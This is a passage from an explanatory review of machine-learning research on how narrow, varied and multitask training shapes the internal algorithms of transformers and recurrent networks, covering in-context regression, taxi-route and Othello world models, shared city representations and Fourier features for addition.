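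The networks needed to train on far fewer than all the possible problems. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of input dimensions from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, although the range of possible problems grew exponentially. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but worsened performance somewhat. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) later found that the transition persists when the training problems share some structure instead of pointing in every direction equally.

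### Loss against complexity

A network can settle on ridge regression even when recalling the training problems would lower its loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between how well a method fits the data and how complicated it is. They trained transformers on the same kind of regression, on a classification task, and on estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a series of draws. In all three, the networks' predictions were close to those of a recall method, close to those of a general method, or somewhere between the two.

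For a network trained for $N$ steps on $D$ distinct problems, Wurgaft and colleagues write the log-odds in favour of recall as

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

The first term is the evidence for recall. $\Delta L$ is how much lower recall's average loss is on the training problems, and this advantage counts for more as training goes on, with diminishing returns when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The second term is the penalty for recall's greater complexity. It grows with $D$ because recall must store every problem, while the general method stays the same size. The team estimated complexity by running ordinary compression software on the code and data each method needs, and fitted the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' behaviour.

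Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network favours the general method. Later, if there are few enough problems, recall's lower loss outweighs its complexity and the network switches. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^*(D) = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio of penalty to advantage would quadruple the training time before the switch. With many problems, the switch might come so late that no one trains long enough to see it.

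With three constants fitted to only some of the training conditions, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions, and it did about as well on the urn task. It also captured the effect of network size. Networks with wider MLP layers behaved as though they penalized complexity less, and they relied more on recall.

#### Whether the threshold is permanent

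Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues measured how far their networks were from ridge regression and saw the distance shrink throughout training. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance to both ridge regression and recall, and found that both distances can shrink at once. In networks trained on 256 or 512 problems, the distance to recall shrank faster, so the networks became relatively closer to recall even while they still handled new problems well. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such networks to switch to recall eventually, though it might take a very long time.

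*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers evidence that the threshold could be permanent in some settings. As the number of training problems $K$ approached about 7,000, the time before a network began to memorise grew roughly as $(7000-K)^{-2}$. If that trend holds, a network trained on 7,000 problems would never switch. This is a hypothesis based on extrapolation, but Wurgaft's formula also allows for it. When there are so many problems that both methods give nearly the same predictions, recall has almost no advantage in loss, and the time of the switch approaches infinity.

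The late switch in Li and Webb's networks went in the opposite direction, from a statistical shortcut to the general rule. Wurgaft's formula could account for this if the network learned the shortcut first because it was simpler to implement, and the rule later replaced it because it had a lower loss. At 95% accuracy, there was still some error for the rule to remove. But Li and Webb attribute the switch to pressure towards a more compressed solution. Measuring the loss and complexity of both solutions in their networks would help decide between these explanations, but no one has done so yet.

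In the regression studies, Raventós and Wurgaft compared the networks' predictions with those of two ideal methods, without intervening on the networks' internal steps. A network whose predictions closely match those of ridge regression might still be approximating it with many local rules. The role swap was designed to fill this gap.

### Taxi routes and Othello records

More varied data also helped networks learn the layout of a city. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of moves such as north or south-east. One training set contained the shortest routes, another the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third random walks. In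 all three cases, nearly 100% of the networks' top-ranked moves were legal.

Vafa's team then tested whether the networks behaved as if they had a consistent map. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two routes lead to different places. If a continuation is possible from one place but not the other, the network should allow it only after the route to the first. The team also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with the legal move it ranked lowest.

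| Training routes | Sequences | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes when 10% of moves are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The random walks were more varied, but there were also far more of them. The amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the set with altered street lengths had over ten times as many sequences as the set of shortest routes, and the network trained on it was much larger, yet its scores were hardly better. This check is only partial, since the random-walk set was still about three times as large as the set with altered street lengths.

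The distinction test also puts networks trained on efficient routes at a disadvantage. It counts a continuation as allowed only if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. A network that has correctly learned to avoid needlessly long routes may give legal but inefficient moves a probability below 1%, even if it represents the streets accurately. The detour results don't depend on that cut-off, but detours put these networks in situations that their training data rarely or never included.

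#### A map behind the errors

Even the network trained on random walks scored only 0.50 for compression. The map that Vafa's team reconstructed from its routes included streets pointing in impossible directions, and the team concluded that the network was far from recovering the real map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the same network's internals and reached a different conclusion.

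The researchers found a direction in the network's activations for each intersection. They then edited the network's record of the taxi's location, placing it next to its destination, and checked whether the network's next move would reach the destination from there. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, it did in at least one case. They also activated the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move and checked which intersection's activation increased. The correct neighbour's activation increased the most for 76.6% of streets and ranked in the top five for 93.3%. The network therefore has a largely accurate map and uses it to choose moves.

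The network's errors come mainly from losing track of its position. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. On long and unfamiliar routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and interference from another intersection can make an illegal move look legal. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference restored much of the performance.

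Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, so the test had mostly been measuring how hard the rest of the journey was. The networks trained on shortest routes might therefore also represent more of the map than their low scores indicate, which makes the table better evidence of how reliably each network behaves than of what map it contains.

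#### Champions and random players

The contrast is even sharper in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks from Kenneth Li's team, one trained on championship games and the other on the synthetic games used for Othello-GPT. Both made legal moves when no one interfered with their play. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27.

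When Vafa's team replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of games remained valid for the network trained on synthetic games, but only 5% did for the network trained on championship games. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games cover a small and regular part of what the rules allow, and a network can predict them by learning what good players do in familiar positions. Random players make unusual moves and reach unusual positions, so a network can rely only on the state of the board. However, Vafa's team used networks that were already trained, so it couldn't match the two sets of games for size.

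The synthetic network's high scores are compatible with the local rules that other researchers found inside it. More varied data made the network's behaviour more general, but didn't necessarily produce a single compact procedure.

### Narrow training can be diverse

All of these networks were narrowly trained, yet some learned rules that worked well beyond their training examples and others learned shortcuts. A narrowly trained network learns few tasks, but the examples of each task can be varied or uniform. A shortcut that a study attributes to narrow training may therefore be caused by uniform data instead.

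Varied data must also break the regularity that the shortcut depends on. Training on many solar systems did not push the transformer in the orbit study to learn the law of gravity. In Kawata's task, using new random tokens between the triggers would leave the positional shortcut intact, while changing the number of tokens weakens it.

A broad dataset can have little variety for a particular task. GPT-4 was trained on text about many subjects, but that text probably included few shift ciphers with shifts other than 1, 3 and 13. A small network trained only on ciphers with randomly chosen shifts would have more varied data for this task. If the small network learned a general decoding procedure and GPT-4 did not, the comparison would not be evidence that narrow training favours algorithms.

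The same problem affects the two addition studies. Quirke's small networks trained on fresh sums at every step, whereas a language model trains on whatever sums people have written down. The small networks and the language model could have different mechanisms because of the variety of sums as well as the number of other tasks. To isolate the effect of breadth, an experiment would have to keep the examples of one task fixed and change only what else the network learns.

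## Adding more tasks to one network

Two studies from 2026 come close to that experiment. Park trained small transformers on up to seven kinds of question about the same cities, and Meng and colleagues trained them on up to sixteen tasks about integers or permutations. Both studies kept the total amount of training fixed, so a network with more tasks was trained on fewer examples of each. Even so, both control much more than a comparison between language models can.

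### Seven questions about the same cities

Park's data come from 5,075 real cities on a flat map. Each city has a random identification number, and the network never receives its coordinates. The network trains only on questions with answers, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" for the distance between two cities. The other six tasks are to find the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction, the perimeter of a shape, whether a city lies inside a shape formed by others, and whether two line segments cross. Since every answer depends only on where the cities are, a network could learn each location once and use it for all seven tasks, or it could store what each task needs separately.

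When Park trained a separate network on each task, the networks arranged the cities differently. The distance network arranged them in threads, the angle network on a two-dimensional sheet, and the compass network in clusters. Six of the seven networks answered accurately, and linear probes could recover the coordinates from most of them. Among those six, the CKA similarity between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48.

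Training each network on two tasks instead of one made the networks much more alike. Park compared networks with no task in common, for example one trained on distances and triangle areas and another on perimeters and the inside-or-outside question. Their average CKA in the later layers was about 0.85, and adding a third task did not raise it further. Networks trained on the same pair of tasks from different starting weights also became more similar, with a CKA of at least 0.89.

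The single-task networks are a useful baseline because they have the same design and inputs as the multitask networks. They were also accurate, so a difference in task success can't explain why the multitask networks converged. Park attributes the convergence to task diversity and not just the quantity of data.

However, adding tasks also increased the number of different questions. Every network trained on 42 million questions in total, but each task supplied only 1 million different ones. A single-task network therefore saw each question 42 times, while a two-task network saw twice as many different questions 21 times each. Training a single-task network on 2 million different questions could separate the two effects. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the representations took shape in roughly the first 15% of training, when a single-task network had seen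 each question only about six times.

A multitask network seems to represent a city in the same way whichever task it has to perform. Park's prompts name a task before they name a city, and in one of the paper's checks on its method, changing the task made almost no difference to the city's representation in these networks.

A network trained only on the line-crossing task never got much better than guessing, and probes couldn't recover the cities' coordinates from it. When Park paired the task with any of the other six, the network learned both. Park suggests that the other task teaches the network where the cities are, and that the network can then use those locations for the crossing task. This resembles the parity networks that learned a 16-bit problem only when they also trained on its parts. But training on several tasks can also shorten the long plateaus where learning sometimes stalls,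 so the second task might have helped without teaching the network the cities' locations. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter could edit a city's location inside the trained network and check whether the answers to both tasks change.

### New cities and a divergent task

Park's fine-tuning experiment comes closer to such a test. Park took a network trained on all seven tasks and introduced 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis. Park then trained it on 100,000 questions from a single task, each involving at least one new city, along with some of the original data to prevent forgetting. If all the tasks use the same stored location for each city, learning the new cities through one task should let the network use them in the other six.

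To compare tasks with different units, Park scored the improvement on a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means that the network handles the new cities as well as the old ones. For tasks with numerical answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{NI} = \frac{\log(E_0/E)}{\log(E_0/E_{\text{old}})},$$

where $E_0$ is the error on the new cities before fine-tuning, $E$ is the error afterwards and $E_{\text{old}}$ is the error on ordinary cities. If the error starts at 1,000 and ordinary cities have an error of 10, reducing it to 100 scores 0.5.

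The network could use the new cities to a significant degree in every task after fine-tuning on angles, but only for distances after fine-tuning on distances. The distance questions contained enough information to place the cities. Each new city appeared in about 1,000 questions or more, and the distances to three known cities that don't lie on one line fix a location.

Park then fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks. If the second task does no harm, the result on any task $i$ should match that of the better teacher:

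$$\mathrm{Imp}_i(D_j \cup D_k) = \max\big(\mathrm{Imp}_i(D_j),\, \mathrm{Imp}_i(D_k)\big),$$

where $D_j$ and $D_k$ are the two sets of fine-tuning data and $\mathrm{Imp}_i$ is the improvement on task $i$. Pairs that included distance consistently fell short of this. Adding distance questions therefore damaged what the network would have learned from the other task alone.

To locate the problem, Park trained a probe to read the coordinates of 4,000 ordinary cities from the network's internal representations, then applied it to the new cities. The probe's errors on the new cities were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances as when it didn't. The network had stored enough about the new cities to answer distance questions, but not where it could help with the other tasks. When Park included Atlantis in the original training, the probe placed its cities as accurately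 as any others, so their position in the middle of an ocean wasn't the obstacle.

Park calls distance a "divergent" task because the network trained only on distance had low CKA with the other single-task networks. More generally, the CKA between two single-task networks partly predicted how well fine-tuning on one task carried over to the other, even though the fine-tuned network had learned all seven tasks together. This is only a correlation, and the claim that divergent tasks do harm rests on a single example. Still, the result shows that a network can use a representation shared across tasks to answer questions without updating that representation when it learns something new.

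### Integers and permutations

Meng and colleagues used less uniform sets of tasks. Their 16 integer tasks include addition, multiplication, finding the greatest common divisor and reversing a number's digits. In each of their 32 permutation tasks, the model computes one property of an ordered list, such as the number of descents, which are places where an entry is followed by a smaller one. The list [3,1,4,2] has two descents. They trained four-layer transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks and tested them on tasks they had not learned.

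For integers, linear probes for properties the network hadn't learned improved steadily, from an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the probe predicts) of 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen. A network without attention didn't show the same trend. For permutations, $R^2$ rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight, then fell slightly to 0.301 with sixteen. The result with eight tasks was only about 0.09 above the untrained baseline of 0.215.

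#### One related task

The clearest sign of reuse comes from the predecessor task, which asks for the number before a given one. Meng and colleagues varied what their integer networks learned first, then fine-tuned them on just 20 examples of this task.

| Earlier training | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks, not including successor | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including successor | 72% |
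| The same 8 tasks without successor | 17% |
| 16 tasks, including successor | 21% |
| The same 16 tasks, twice as much training | 36% |

Most of the benefit of the eight tasks depended on one of them, successor, in which the network must give the next number. Accuracy dropped when successor was removed, even though the other seven tasks each received slightly more training, so the drop isn't due to less training on those tasks. The standard deviation across the three training runs was 11 percentage points with all eight tasks and 13 without successor, but the drop was much larger than either.

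The last two rows show why comparing networks by number of tasks alone can be misleading. Each network trained on about 1.28 million examples, so each task got 160,000 with eight tasks but only 80,000 with sixteen. Doubling the sixteen-task network's training, to match the eight-task network's practice on each task, raised its accuracy from 21% to 36%, so less practice explains part of its poor result. The rest may come from the choice of extra tasks or from competition between them. Accuracy on ordinary addition also fell, from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen, but Meng and colleagues didn't report that comparison with equal practice.

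Transfer to the other unlearned tasks was weak. With 20 examples, the eight-task network reached 8% on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder), less than 1% on the least common multiple and 0% on sorting. The researchers chose all three to resemble tasks in the training set. On permutations, a network first trained on sixteen tasks beat one with no earlier training by 12 percentage points at one fine-tuning speed, but by only 3 points at a faster one.

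Training on sixteen related tasks also didn't give the networks procedures that worked for longer numbers. The networks trained on numbers of up to five digits. On numbers of seven to ten digits, they got every addition, multiplication, subtraction and successor question wrong, whatever else they had learned. This doesn't prove that they lacked a carrying procedure, because longer numbers put digits in positions the networks had not had to use before, which is a well-known difficulty for transformers.

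#### The same calculation on a different input

Meng and colleagues also found that networks can learn similar calculations that a comparison on identical inputs would partly miss. The number of "recoils" of a permutation is the number of descents of its inverse, which lists the position of each entry. For example, the inverse of [3,1,4,2] is [2,4,1,3], which has one descent, so the original has one recoil. When the network that counts descents received a permutation and the network that counts recoils received its inverse, their CKA was higher than when both received the same input. The matching transformation gave the highest CKA for all eight pairs of related properties they tested.

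A network trained on both properties could therefore invert the permutation and reuse one counter for descents, but no one has checked whether it would. When Meng and colleagues trained networks on four properties each, increasing the number of related properties between two networks did not reliably raise their centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar their internal representations are. Average CKA ranged from 0.27 to 0.36.

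### Reusable parts in recurrent networks

The most direct evidence of sharing inside one network comes from neuroscience, where researchers use artificial networks as models of how a brain switches between tasks. A recurrent network keeps an internal state and updates it at every moment. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks whose state $\mathbf{h}$ changes according to

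$$\tau \frac{d\mathbf{h}}{dt} = -\mathbf{h} + \sigma\big(W_{\text{rec}}\mathbf{h} + W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b} + \text{noise}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the input, $W_{\text{rec}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ are learned weights, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ is the activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each unit. The input includes a stimulus, a signal to wait or respond, and a rule that identifies the current task.

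Each network learned 15 tasks that laboratories commonly give to animals. In one, the network sees a direction, waits and then responds in that direction. The "anti" version of this task requires a response in the opposite direction. Other tasks involve comparing stimuli or sorting them into categories. Many of the tasks share steps, such as remembering a direction.

To find out whether two tasks use the same step, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, states in which the network stays as long as its input doesn't change. A network can remember a direction by having a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The researchers then gradually changed the rule input from one task to the other:

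$$\mathbf{u}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{u}_1 + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If the fixed points move smoothly as $\alpha$ increases, the tasks use the same structure in slightly different positions. If the relevant fixed point jumps or changes from stable to unstable, the tasks probably use different structures, although another path between the two inputs might still connect those structures.

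Tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring, and two categorisation tasks used the same decision boundary. But a task that required an immediate response and one that required a delayed response in the opposite direction shared nothing that this method could detect, and three of the 15 tasks had a step that no other task used. Tasks therefore shared mechanisms when they had steps in common, not simply because they were in the same network.

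Driscoll and colleagues confirmed that these structures causally affect performance by using lesions, a form of ablation that switches off a whole group of units. They grouped units by the parts of the tasks in which the units were most active. Switching off one group impaired only the tasks with a delayed response, and switching off another mainly impaired the anti tasks. Learning several tasks therefore produced shared components in these networks, and some are fairly general, such as the ring, which can hold any direction.

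Reuse also made learning faster. The researchers first trained networks on other tasks, then taught them a new one: remembering a direction and responding in the opposite direction. For the new task, they trained only the weights from its rule input, one per unit, and froze the rest. Networks that had learned just two earlier tasks, one that involved remembering a direction and one that involved reversing it, learned the new task about as quickly and as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. When neither earlier task involved a reversal, learning was slow and unreliable. As with successor and predecessor, whether the earlier tasks contained the right parts mattered more than how many tasks there were.

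Other research supports this. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that learning several tasks helps feedforward networks, which have no internal state, learn new ones from few examples. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same patterns of brain activity represented the relevant information in more than one task. Sharing is therefore not limited to artificial networks or to the way they learn. But in all these studies the experimenters chose tasks that have parts in common, and no one knows how much of ordinary text has that structure.

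### When separate computations look mixed

Whether a network appears to have specialised parts can depend on its activation function. Earlier work with the same kind of cognitive tasks found distinct clusters of units in networks that used softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, whose output is always positive. Networks that used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, mostly seemed to mix their tasks. Driscoll and colleagues suspected that the tanh networks had similar modules that were not aligned with individual units.

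Two tasks could depend on the same units and still be independent. For example, in a network with two units, one task might depend on the sum of their values and the other on the difference. Switching off either unit would harm both tasks, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the tasks completely.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested for such rotations. They chose two tasks with no common steps: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In the softplus network, 74% of the units were specialised for one task, compared with 30% in the tanh network. They then searched for a transformation $Q$ of the network's state that puts what the network needs for each task into a separate set of coordinates. To test it, they computed $\mathbf{z} = Q\mathbf{h}$, set one task's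 coordinates to zero and converted the result back with $Q^{-1}$.

If the computations are separate, removing each task's coordinates should impair that task and spare the other. Saha and colleagues combined both effects into a score, where 0 means no such separation.

| What the researchers removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
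| Directions found by any well-behaved linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The rotation shows that much of the tanh network's machinery for the two tasks is separate. A study that removed only individual units would have concluded that both tasks use the same machinery. The separation is weaker than in the softplus network, though. The figures also cover only one pair of unrelated tasks, so they don't show how separate the machinery would be for tasks with common steps.

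Methods that remove whole neurons can miss this kind of separation, which may be one reason Michaud's team couldn't isolate a small Llama model's Python skill. Counting neurons that are active in several tasks is likely to overestimate sharing for the same reason.

### The choice of tasks

Researchers have long known that it matters which tasks a network learns together, although large-scale multitask training is typically based on the assumption, as Park notes, that variety leads to rich representations. Meng and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which the choice of tasks affected whether joint training helped. Those experiments did not establish what makes a good combination, a question researchers can study more easily by building the tasks themselves.

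In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) defined each task by two cues. One specifies which feature of the stimulus is relevant, such as colour or shape, and the other specifies which finger to respond with. Four features and four fingers make 16 tasks. They trained networks on some of these tasks until the networks performed them almost perfectly, then tested the networks on the rest without further training.

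A plain MLP got 44% of new tasks right after learning eight tasks and 66% after learning twelve, where guessing would give 12.5%. Which tasks it learned also mattered, even when the number stayed the same. For example, a network might learn to judge colour and shape with either of two fingers, and size and orientation with either of the other two. It has then learned eight tasks and seen every cue, but no task links the first group of cues to the second. In a connected set, a chain of tasks links every cue to every other. The MLP got 38–43% of new tasks right after connected sets, but at most 16% after disconnected ones. Networks with extra layers that let the cues control which information passes through got 54–88% right after connected sets and 0–65% after disconnected ones.

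These networks all learned their first tasks equally well, so a lack of practice can't explain the difference. Two datasets with the same number of tasks can therefore lead to very different amounts of reuse. The number of tasks is a poor measure of breadth without an account of which parts the tasks share.

#### Faces and objects

Some tasks that seem closely related may call for different features. Recognising faces and recognising objects both involve assigning a label to an image. *A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment by Dobs and colleagues, who trained two image networks of the same design, one on faces and the other on objects. Each did worse than the other on the task it wasn't trained for. The best features for one task are evidently not the best for the other, so training one network on both should favour keeping at least some of the processing separate.

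Training a separate network for each task doesn't show how a single network would divide its resources between them. Early features such as edges could be useful for both tasks even if later features were not. Joint training can also make the tasks interact. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on different combinations of face and object tasks. They link pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in inanimate objects, to optimisation for recognising both faces and objects.

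### What makes tasks share

The contrast between cities and permutations suggests that sharing depends on what the tasks have in common and how much capacity that takes to store. Networks trained on two separate pairs of city tasks had a CKA of about 0.85, while networks trained on two separate sets of four permutation properties had about 0.3. All the city tasks depend on the locations of 5,075 cities, which are not in the prompt, so the network has to memorise them. Storing them again for every task would take a lot of capacity. A permutation is fully visible in the prompt, and a network can compute many of its properties without a large common step. By the earlier calculation of storage requirements, the city tasks should therefore favour sharing much more strongly than the permutation tasks. Comparing CKA scores across such different experiments is risky, but the calculation could be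 tested by making the same tasks depend on larger or smaller sets of memorised facts.

Tasks seem to share mechanisms even when a network has enough capacity to keep them separate. Driscoll and colleagues expected that small networks might share because they lacked capacity, so they trained networks nearly ten times as large and removed the noise. To their surprise, tasks still shared fixed points. This counts against the claim that a network with enough capacity will keep a separate rule for each task. However, the researchers' standard training penalises large weights and high activity, which may favour compact solutions at any size. In Park's study, too, a network with about four times as many weights still failed to integrate the new cities properly when the fine-tuning data included distances.

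Sharing also requires that what improves one task doesn't damage another. If a training step of size $\eta$ follows the gradient of task A's loss, the loss on task B changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B.$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and learning A also improves B. When they point in opposing directions, learning A makes B worse. When they are perpendicular, learning one task does not affect the other, and training does not immediately push the network to use shared mechanisms for both.

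Zhang and colleagues found that conflicting updates can make a network forget tasks it has already learned. They trained networks on a first set of tasks, then on the remaining combinations, and then tested the first set again. Among the connected sets, the plain MLP forgot more when the tasks were more closely linked, and its accuracy on the original tasks ranged from 53% to 72%. Networks in which cues controlled the flow of information kept at least 90% accuracy. Shared parts are thus easier to overwrite, and a network may need a way to use them selectively before sharing helps.

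Park hypothesizes that gradients from training on distances update directions in the network that the other tasks don't use, so new cities aren't added to the map the tasks share. Park hasn't established this. But the same network originally learned distances alongside the other six tasks, and when that training included Atlantis, the Atlantis cities took their proper places on the map. Whether distance shares its representation with the other tasks therefore depends on whether the network learns them together.

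## One task learned by two routes: addition

Park and Meng used tasks they designed themselves. Addition allows a comparison that includes ordinary text, because researchers have trained networks of the same design to add both from random weights and after pretraining as language models, and have examined enough of these networks internally to compare their methods as well as their accuracy.

### Adding by rotation

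The best-understood case of narrow training is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4, because 16 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add like this with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network trained on a fixed subset of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised these and began to answer new ones correctly only after much more training, an example of grokking.

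By then the network had arranged the numbers around circles and was adding them by rotation. On the 12-hour clock, the number $n$ lies at an angle of $30n$ degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, the position of 4. A network can store an angle $x$ as $\cos x$ and $\sin x$ and add two angles by multiplying these values:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

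It then has to turn the combined angle into an answer. For numbers $a$ and $b$ and a modulus $p$, it gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$s(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where $k$ runs over a few whole numbers. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. On the 12-hour clock with only $k=1$, the right answer of 4 scores 1, but its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87. Adding a term with $k=5$ raises the score of 4 to 2, while no other number scores above 1. Using several values of $k$ therefore makes the right answer stand out.

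This method is an algorithm because one short description covers every sum. Nanda, Chan and colleagues also found that the rotation developed gradually while the network was still getting new sums wrong. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, when training removed the memorised answers. A narrow task and a small, fixed dataset were therefore enough to produce a general procedure.

However, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could lead it to learn a different algorithm from the same sums. Modular addition also suits rotation unusually well, because its numbers wrap around in a circle. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so it is less obvious why a network would use circles for it.

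### GPT-2 with and without pretraining

Circles still appear when a model does ordinary addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers, each up to 260, phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". GPT-2 has a single token for each number up to 520, so it has to produce the whole answer at once. After fine-tuning, it got 99.74% of new sums right.

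To see how it did this, Zhou and colleagues examined the scores that each layer contributes to the possible answers. Fourier analysis can express any list of scores for the numbers from 0 to 520 as a sum of waves. A wave that repeats every two numbers can favour all the even numbers, one that repeats every ten can favour all the numbers with a certain last digit, and one with a period of 520 favours one broad region of the number line. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, all of which help to determine the last digit.

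The researchers also worked out what the network would answer on the test sums if it stopped at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, its answers were usually wrong, but often within 10 of the correct total. Later layers made them exact. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer favoured even numbers, and a later attention layer favoured numbers with the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. If the network has narrowed the answer to between 103 and 113, a last digit of 8 leaves only 108. The same method could add 17 and 95 without a separate step for the carry, because a last digit of 2 and a total around 110 give 112.

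The researchers then tested whether the network needs these waves by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. The table shows the accuracy after each removal. Long waves have periods above about 10, and short waves have periods of about 10 or less.

| Layers filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

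The MLP layers mostly supply the rough size of the answer, while the attention layers contribute more to computing exact remainders. Removing the long waves from the MLP layers caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing the short waves from the attention layers caused only errors smaller than 6.

#### What the untrained network lacked

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network on the same sums from random weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were off by no more than 2. Its layers showed no strong short waves, so it apparently estimated the size of the answer without working out the remainder. It was trained for 500 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the pretrained network, so less training on addition doesn't explain the difference.

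In an experiment with a smaller model, GPT-2-small, pretraining helped by supplying token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. Trained from random weights, the model got only 53.95% of new sums right. When the researchers instead took the embeddings from the pretrained model, kept them fixed, and started all other weights at random, accuracy rose to 100% in all five training runs and the network learned much faster.

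In this experiment, the pretrained network got its representation of numbers from broad training and learned the procedure for adding them from narrow training. A network that starts from random weights treats the token for 93 as no more closely related to the token for 94 than to any other. The training set had 27,400 sums, so each number appeared as an addend only about 210 times. From those examples, the network had to learn how each number relates to the others, which is information the pretrained embedding table already contains.

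The table also contains other information about numbers, such as their size, so the result doesn't prove that the periodic features were what helped. Removing only those features from the table and training again would be a more direct test. Some support comes from adding the features instead. In *FoNE* (2025), several of the same researchers built periodic features into number embeddings by hand and found that this improved the learning of arithmetic.

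#### Errors that end in zero

Models that had not been fine-tuned on addition showed similar signs. Zhou and colleagues gave two open models, GPT-J and Phi-2, four worked examples before each question. When GPT-J answered wrongly, it was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and Phi-2 in 73%. In both models, the layers' outputs contained the same short waves as those in GPT-2-XL. The researchers couldn't inspect the layers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's PaLM-2, but all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's.

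An error of exactly 10 leaves the last digit right, as the wave account predicts if the estimate of size is slightly off. But someone who adds column by column and forgets a carry also gets an answer wrong by 10 or 100. The errors of these older models are therefore compatible with very different mechanisms.

### Why a periodic pattern proves little

Later work by some of the same researchers shows that periodic features can be misleading. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways networks can come to represent numbers alike. In spectral convergence, the number embeddings have strong waves, or spikes, at periods of 2, 5 and 10. In geometric convergence, the embeddings also separate numbers by remainder, so a linear probe can pick out, for instance, all the numbers that end in 7.

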